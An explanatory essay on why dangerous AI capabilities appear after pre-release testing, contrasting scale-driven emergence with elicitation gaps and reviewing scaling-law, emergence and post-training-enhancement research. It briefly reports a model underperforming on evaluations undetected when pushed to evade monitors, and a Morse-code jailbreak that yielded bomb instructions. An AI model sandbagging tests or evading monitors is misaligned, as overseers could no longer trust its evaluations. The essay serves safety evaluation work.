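# Elicitation gaps and scale-driven emergence as sources of capability surprise after AI evaluations

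## How models are tested before release, and how later discoveries can overtake the test

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Testers check, for instance, whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or could break into a well-protected computer network without human guidance. The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

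Sometimes an ability that matters for safety is discovered only after the tests used to decide whether to release a model. Researchers offer two main explanations for these post-evaluation surprises. The first is scale-driven emergence, in which a new and larger training run produces an ability that smaller models lacked. The second is an elicitation gap, the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone could get the same model to do with better methods. In this case, the model already had the ability when it was tested, but the testers failed to draw it out. The two explanations call for different precautions. A developer who tests every new model thoroughly has a fair chance of catching abilities that come with new models, but this routine doesn't catch abilities that users draw out of an unchanged model after its release as they get better at using it.

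### From the first training run to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model that the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, went through the usual stages. The large and expensive one is pre-training, in which the developer feeds an enormous body of text and other data through a network and adjusts its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a pre-training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and "scale" in this debate usually means training compute.

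The next stage, post-training, turns a general predictor of text into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During post-training, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests.

When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Anthropic therefore had a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, as well as snapshots from various points in training. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that such a version matters because attackers can get past refusals with adversarial prompts, undo them through a company's own fine-tuning service, or steal the weights. They add that developers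 may train skills and refusals together, so an earlier copy without refusals does not always exist and may have to be built. In early 2025 they found that outside testers mostly saw only the version with safeguards. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was giving outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

Dangerous-capability tests are sets of tasks, and how well a model does depends on how testers run them. Testers write a prompt, the input that sets the task, and choose a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write while it works. They may also run the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, and may fine-tune it on similar tasks first. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation.

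The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then released one set of weights in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

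Comparing a test result with a threshold takes judgement. In a test of manipulation, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too near the top to tell models apart. According to a forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a 427-fold speedup with one experimental scaffold on a task with a 100-fold threshold, and Anthropic based its verdict on autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and qualitative impressions. OpenAI has a standing body for such decisions, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini before their launch, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

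### One score, two variables

P(m, e) is the rate at which model m succeeds on a fixed set of tasks under elicitation effort e. The model m is the finished result of a particular large training run. The effort e is everything testers do to get good performance from m: the prompts, the scaffold and its tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, and any fine-tuning they add for the purpose. Counting fine-tuning as part of e is a convention, since fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The convention leaves open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or adds a new one.

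A test measures how one model performs with one set of elicitation methods. Suppose a developer treats 50% on some set of hacking tasks as the danger level and releases a model that scores 10%. A year later, somebody reports 60% on the same tasks. If a new, larger model reached that score with the old methods, the verdict on the original model still stands. If somebody found a better way to use the original model, that verdict no longer holds. New models tend to arrive together with new methods, so the reported score often reflects both changes, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

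*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a clear example of the effect of changing elicitation. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built a new scaffold. With it, the same model, without retraining, exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

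Extra attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5% and k = 20, this is about 64%. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked needs only one success, so a low score on single attempts may offer little reassurance.

The time a model is given also affects test results. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that, in Anthropic's tests of exploit-writing, Claude Opus 5 performed nearly as well as the stronger Mythos 5 on a two-hour budget but fell behind it at six hours. Testers who stopped at two hours would have seen little of the difference.

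After release, e keeps changing in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. This need not involve a surprise, but it means that within a month of launch people could use Astra in a form that did not exist as a product when the card was first published.

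All of this assumes that somebody set the right tasks. If nobody did, there is no score to overtake, and an ability can go unnoticed under any m and any e. This third possibility is a coverage gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI system that consistently provided instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Presumably nobody had thought to try Morse code. One could call it a new prompt, and so a change in e, but more effort on requests in plain English would not have exposed the problem.

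Test coverage depends on which risks someone has listed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrated on three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also set out risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. An unusually manipulative model could have passed every test that the earlier list called for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that tests can also fail when evaluators assess components one by one and the behaviour that matters appears only when the components work together.

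### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a clumsy prompt, too small a budget, or no access to a necessary tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. It draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

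Let P*(m) be the highest value of P(m, e) over every possible e. Whatever effort e₁ the testers chose, P(m, e₁) ≤ P*(m), so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. It would also be an upper bound only if e₁ was the best possible effort, and Barnett and Thiergart stress that there is no principled way to tell whether it was.

A test score sets a lower bound on a model's ability only for the tasks in the test, which are stand-ins for real work. Bengio and colleagues observe that models can often reach right answers on multiple-choice questions by shortcuts, and that results before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. They call this mismatch the "evaluation gap". It is easy to confuse with the elicitation gap, which makes tests understate ability, but it frequently has the opposite effect. A high score on virology questions shows that a model can answer such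 questions, but is much weaker evidence of skill in laboratory work. Scores can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

A failed attempt to elicit an ability can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart hold that such a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent, which seems right for a quick test. But a developer worried about misuse needs to know the highest success rate that a likely attacker could reach, which may be well below P*(m). If the testers have the version that never refuses, can fine-tune it, and have more skill and money than the attackers, their failure is some evidence that the attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss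 abilities of this sort. They also point out that the testers' advantage disappears once the weights are public or stolen.

The reasoning does not apply to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran a harsher trial, in which it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, and found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection. Because Astra was acting under instruction, the result is evidence that it can hide an ability, but little evidence of how often it would.

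### What counts as a surprise

People in this debate use the word "surprise" for at least three different things, and someone can win an argument about one by citing evidence about another.

Models can develop abilities that forecasters did not expect. Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated. They define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Such surprises can be harmless if the developer's tests catch the new ability before release, because the developer can then respond to it.

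The public may also not learn of an ability until a company announces it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, so outsiders will regularly learn of things that insiders have known for some time. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that after several days of internal evaluations the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", a level defined in its safety rules. OpenAI confirmed the level when it released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, if it has suitable tools and access, needs no step-by-step human help to discover unknown security flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of strongly defended systems through them. The news was startling,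 but the tests had worked. OpenAI knew what the model could do before releasing it and had strengthened its safeguards, including those for its own staff's use of the model.

Finally, an ability can contradict the developer's own tests. The developer tested the model, concluded that it was below the threshold, and released it with safeguards to match, but somebody later got the model to show the ability. This is the main concern, because the safeguards are then too weak while people are already using the model. A better elicitation method can cause this kind of surprise directly, by changing e. A larger training run produces a new model, whose abilities don't contradict a test of the old one. It can cause this kind of surprise only if the developer applied the old result to the new model, for example between scheduled tests, or if the tests of the new model missed an ability gained from the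 run.

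## The view that larger training runs are the main source of surprise

A developer planning a larger training run can estimate quite precisely how much better the new model will predict text, but not which new things it will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) bases its case for scale as a source of surprise on this mismatch.

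Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, falls predictably as developers increase training compute, data and parameters together. This relationship, called a scaling law, follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A company can use it to estimate the loss of an expensive training run before paying for the run.

Specific abilities may not improve as predictably as loss does. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They worry that predictable loss encourages companies to build ever larger models whose specific abilities the companies can't predict.

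### The original curves

This view's best-known example is arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. Google models that wrote short programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

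These models are long obsolete, and the curves matter now mainly because the argument began with them. The curves also have few data points. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size, and models of intermediate sizes might have shown a steady rise. Ganguli and colleagues accepted that these abilities were harmless, but argued that harmful ones could arrive in the same way, with no sign of them in smaller models.

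Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend of the smaller models. They drew up a table of 23 entries, with the scale at which each first appeared. Five of them give an idea of the range:

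| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
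| Judging the meaning of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Thirteen of the 23 entries are prompting or fine-tuning methods, such as chain-of-thought prompting, that helped only the larger models, so even this catalogue is not only about training runs.

The last row of the table supports the case for scale particularly well. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when it saw a single worked example. Its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the same general design, and used about ten times as much compute for the 540-billion-parameter version as for the 62-billion-parameter version. The larger version passed the test. The people who knew GPT-3 best had misidentified the cause of its failure, and someone drawing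 up a list of dangerous abilities to rule out could make the same mistake.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, had not. PaLM 62B was smaller than both and had used less training compute. The researchers suggest that better data and changes to the architecture may explain this. If a regulator exempted every model below a given size, the exemption would therefore become less safe each year.

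### From a curve to a regulatory problem

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the finding to argue for government oversight. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argue that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, and call this the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They cite the sudden gains in Wei's catalogue, noting that the claim is debated, and add that a general-purpose model could be good at so many things that testing for all of them is nearly impossible.

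The danger grows if the model spreads before anyone notices the ability. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites. Someone could also steal a model before its release, when testing may not have finished.

Proponents of this view recommend precautions tied to the training run. They say developers should assess the risks before training starts, avoid large jumps in ability between generations, and test thoroughly before release. They also say regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous, and could start by identifying models trained with very large amounts of compute. They estimated that a threshold of 10^26 operations would exceed the compute used for any model trained by then.

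Anderljung and colleagues treat scale as one of several sources of unexpected abilities. They also list enhancements made after deployment: fine-tuning on new data, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, tools such as search engines, automated searches for better prompts, and programs built around a model. They observe that users have repeatedly got more out of models than the developers expected, so they want developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a released model emerges. A rule that required tests only at each new training run would miss the effects of enhancements made after deployment.

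### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with independent probability p, and earns credit only when all ten are right, its expected score is p^10. That is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, about 11% at p = 0.8, and about 60% at p = 0.95. If p rises steadily with scale, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the success rate on each step never jumps. Small tests make the effect look stronger. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and will seem to lack the ability.

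Schaeffer and colleagues use scaling laws to model p, the probability of producing the right token. They suppose that the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. Then p is exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L. If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises. They concede that real errors are not independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

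They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a series of steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring can also turn a small change into a jump. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% earns nothing, but a shift of one or two percentage points earns it full marks. More than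 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, multiple choice and exact match. For LaMDA, the jumps vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced an apparent jump. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They add that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family where one could appear.

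Their paper claims only that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open that language models can have emergent ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Schaeffer and his colleagues also couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or several other models behind the original claims. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, disputes that the abilities "evaporate". It also notes that the analysis of BIG-Bench used a high threshold for calling a result emergent, which would reduce the number of metrics under which any emergent abilities appeared.

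### Why a jump in the whole task can still matter

An intruder who completes nine steps of a ten-step break-in has usually gained little, so for threats of this kind, the all-or-nothing score is the one that corresponds to the harm. Raising p, the success rate on each step, from 0.8 to 0.95 turns a tool that fails nine times in ten into one that works more often than not. The harm can therefore rise sharply even when success on each step improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about.

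On this reply, the jumps still matter but are somewhat less mysterious. If the steps improve smoothly, someone who measured them might have seen the jump coming, and the surprise would be partly due to the tests. In 2022 such jumps were hard to predict. Wei and colleagues looked at six BIG-Bench tasks and found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. Later forecasting methods may do better, but they can only help with abilities that someone has thought to measure.

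Many real threats are also less brittle than the ten-step example, because a skilled attacker can carry out the step the model fails at. Partial help is therefore already useful, and the danger grows more gradually.

A steep curve also doesn't by itself show that scale caused the gain, because p^10 rises just as steeply whatever raises p. Suppose a model with p = 0.8 runs, without further training, in a scaffold that detects a failed step and allows one retry. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting through each step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to about 66%.

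### Loss thresholds and lucky runs

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases in which progress wasn't smooth even on a smooth metric, so scoring can't fully explain emergence. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

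On eight sets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at the level of guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. Smaller models that had seen fewer than 500 billion tokens of text never did better than guessing. When Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. They therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. Under this definition, performance stays at chance until the loss drops below some threshold η, and rises as the loss falls further.

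Du and colleagues also checked the two exam sets with smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but no model did better than 0.75 before the threshold, and with four options a model can reach 0.75 by giving each a probability of 25%. A smoothly improving Brier score can thus reflect more even guessing, with no gain in knowledge. This weakens the LaMDA result but doesn't refute it, because the models and tasks were different.

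The evidence supports an amended form of the scale view. For some abilities, scores do stay flat up to a threshold, and tests of smaller or less-trained models give no warning. But past the threshold scores climbed gradually, so a developer who tests often during training has a chance to notice. Model size alone is also a poor guide to when the climb begins, because more or better data can push a smaller model past the threshold. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

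Other developers also cannot simply watch for a loss of 2.2, because the figure depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that larger scales may bring no new thresholds. Nobody knows whether an ability that no model has yet shown has a threshold, or where it would be.

Chance may also determine which side of a jump a model lands on. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of models at each of several sizes, varying the seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data. One task tested whether a model could add longer numbers than it had seen in training. At many sizes, the copies did either well or badly, with few in between.

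A researcher who trains one model per size could draw opposite conclusions from this split. If every run happens to land in the same group, performance changes smoothly with size. If one run lands in the higher group after several in the lower, the ability seems to emerge at that size, even though other models of that size still lack it and some smaller ones may already have had it. Companies do not train their largest models many times to measure how much results vary, so they would have difficulty telling whether a new ability came from reaching a critical size or from chance variation between runs. Adding long numbers is a narrow test, and the same split may not occur in the abilities of commercial models. If it does, failing to find an ability in one run offers limited reassurance about the next, even at the same size.

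### Where the disagreement stands

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a sudden rise on a benchmark is not emergence in the sense used in physics or biology. In those fields, the term requires a new and simpler description of a system, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of individual molecules, but the change need not be abrupt. Havlík (2025) argues, by contrast, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities are truly emergent because they come from very many simple parts interacting in ways nobody can practically predict. He thinks the quarrels over metrics and loss thresholds miss this. Safety testers don't need to settle the terminology, because what matters for a release decision is whether there were warning signs in earlier models.

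Researchers have not agreed on that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents emergent abilities as among the most interesting results of scaling and their suddenness as contested, and cites the same exchange between Wei and Schaeffer. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, emphasise unpredictability. An ability that improved smoothly could still meet their definition of an emergent capability if nobody had known what to measure.

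They also report that larger initial training runs continue to improve models, but that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply afterwards, including refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. The original curves, which plotted ability against the size of the initial training run, are therefore a less complete guide to new abilities than they were in 2022. Some of the newer gains still come from training that a developer finishes before the release tests, so testing each new model can catch them. But users can often increase the computing power a model spends on an answer after the tests are over, so the tests may miss the resulting gains.

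## The view that abilities testers failed to draw out are the main source

A released model can stay the same for years while people find better ways to use it. Those who see the elicitation gap as the main source of surprise start from the difference in effort before and after release. A test team has limited staff and a release date to meet. After release, far more people try the model, for longer and on tasks the testers never considered, using methods that may not have existed during the tests. To be confident that they had found all of the model's abilities, the testers would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who will use the model later.

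A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so later attempts can raise the best known result but, barring scoring errors, can't lower it. This means that testers' errors will be underestimates, but it doesn't show how large they are. If the testers had already come close to the best possible performance, even many more attempts would add very little.

Later users may also have help from newer models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had various models write scaffolds for the same weak model, GPT-5.4-mini. The weak model improved when it wrote its own scaffolds, but it improved much more when stronger models wrote them. The largest gains came with scaffolds that had the structure of the task written into them, so some of the skill may have belonged to the stronger model. Even so, a model that has passed its tests may later be used inside a scaffold written by a newer model.

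In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of how much such methods improve models. They reviewed 16 post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a trained model without repeating the initial large training run, and sorted them into five kinds.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

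Tool enhancements give the model access to other software, such as a calculator or search engine. The model writes a request, and the result goes into the text it is working from. Models often need some fine-tuning to learn when and how to do this. To build WebGPT, researchers recorded people using a web browser to answer questions and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations.

Prompting enhancements change only the input. A user can put a few solved examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, those examples include the reasoning behind each answer. The model then writes out its own intermediate steps, which helps with problems that take several steps.

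Scaffolding enhancements use a program to organise many calls to the model. The program may split a job into parts, hand them to copies of the model, store notes, and return error messages so that the model can try again. One scaffold, LATS, treats a task as a tree of possible actions. It tries some, estimates which branches look promising, and has the model reflect on its failures. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed the larger GPT-4 with basic prompting.

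Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one. The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is to fine-tune a copy of the model as a verifier, which predicts whether a proposed solution is correct. On mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter model that used a verifier to pick from 100 attempts beat a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning. Standard text cleaning often strips out mathematical symbols, so the developers of Minerva collected scientific papers with the formulas intact and fine-tuned PaLM on them. Another group had a model write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked.

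### Converting the gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics exam and ten on a general-knowledge quiz are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
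2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance as much as using five times the training compute would have. The definition assumes developers trained the models efficiently, so that C is the least compute that could have given p. If f(C) is the performance of ordinary models trained with compute C, then C′ = f⁻¹(p*).

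Few papers test enough models to trace f, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one. An ordinary model would need at least as much compute as the larger one to match the small one, so the larger model's compute divided by the small model's is a lower bound on the gain.

One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, and the fine-tuning roughly 0.1% of that. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On another group of question-answering tests, it beat a model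 with seven times its training compute. It showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it could use a translator.

The table gives one technique of each kind, with estimates from Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | 1 to more than 20, depending on the task | about 0.1% | unchanged |
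| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 or more on several benchmarks | none | about 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, on programming problems | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier with 100 attempts | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science and engineering, more than 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

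Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. These figures exclude labour, which can be considerable. For one verifier, people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps.

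Because these techniques cost little, many more people can improve a model than could train one. Some, including prompting and most scaffolds, need no fine-tuning, so ordinary customers of a closed model can use them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited these estimates and suggested that model release policies may need to anticipate such enhancements. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, a margin that triggers safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

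### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and those papers rarely offered clean comparisons. Toolformer and GPT-3, for example, differ in design and training data as well as compute, so tools may not account for all of Toolformer's advantage. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative as a group.

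The estimates for chain-of-thought prompting show how fragile the numbers can be. The original estimate came from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, making it harder for the small model with chain-of-thought prompting to match. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where this kind of prompting helps most, so PaLM's poor training may explain only part of the drop.

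A huge compute-equivalent gain can mean that more training compute hardly helps on the benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a score and an enhancement adds d points, the gain is 10^(d/b), which grows without limit as b approaches zero. Davidson and colleagues estimated b from just two models on one question-answering test and got 15 points. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, so its gain was 10^(39/15), or about 400. The same kind of calculation gave Minerva, with majority voting, a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, and they regard gains that large as implausible.

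The measure can't be calculated for tasks that no ordinary model can do. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and carry out chemical syntheses. No amount of extra training would let a model do this without the equipment, so there is no C′ to calculate. The measure may therefore exclude the enhancements most likely to alarm a safety tester.

The sample also favours successes, because researchers publish techniques that work and may choose benchmarks on which those techniques work best. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias by generally keeping the highest estimate when a benchmark offered several comparisons. But many of their figures are lower bounds, which errs in the opposite direction, and the paper alone doesn't show which error is larger.

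Many gains are narrow. A system that retrieved similar passages while predicting text had a compute-equivalent gain of 43 on one collection of text and almost none on two others. More training compute tends to help with many tasks, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because an improvement confined to finding software flaws could still be dangerous.

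Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques serve the same task, so one cannot assume that three enhancements worth a factor of 5 each would together be worth a factor of 125. The little evidence they found fits this. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six enhancements one after another to a 1-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score.

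Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure the elicitation gap, because it compares an enhanced model with a plain one, and competent testers already use tools, scaffolds and step-by-step reasoning. They can be surprised by the further gains from methods that arrive later. Davidson and colleagues give a few examples of such gains. Verifiers trained on human checks of every step in a solution, instead of only the final answer, added a further factor of about 8. Other techniques, such as majority voting, may be one-time improvements.

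Some later improvements come as new models, which developers can test before release. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1. It found a gain of around 10 on three tests of science and mathematics.

### Capability as a property of the whole system

Several works from 2026 go further and reject the idea that a model has a level of capability that a developer could measure once and for all. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that offensive capability, the ability to attack computer systems, belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. They call a provider's own assessment "structurally incomplete" because it records only what the provider's prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning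 budget brought out. They want providers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the test conditions.

Their own experiment supports part of this argument. They planted nine flaws in a small program and set a 1.2-billion-parameter model to find them. The model found all nine when it ran inside a full pipeline with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and software that detects memory errors. Without the handmade parts, it triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line of code for only two.

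The experiment shows that a whole system's score can badly mislead people about the model inside it, but not that the model had a hidden ability. Conventional software did nearly all the work, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model. Because Riegler and colleagues had refined the pipeline against these same nine flaws, they place little weight on the perfect score and more on the gap between the two results.

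AgentFlow, a project that Riegler and colleagues cite, offers better evidence for the elicitation view because it involves capable models. Publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model had success rates from 20% to 80% on 89 computer tasks. AgentFlow's automated search for better scaffolds then helped an open-weight model find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The search ran for seven days on 192 specialised chips, which most people couldn't afford but a well-funded attacker could.

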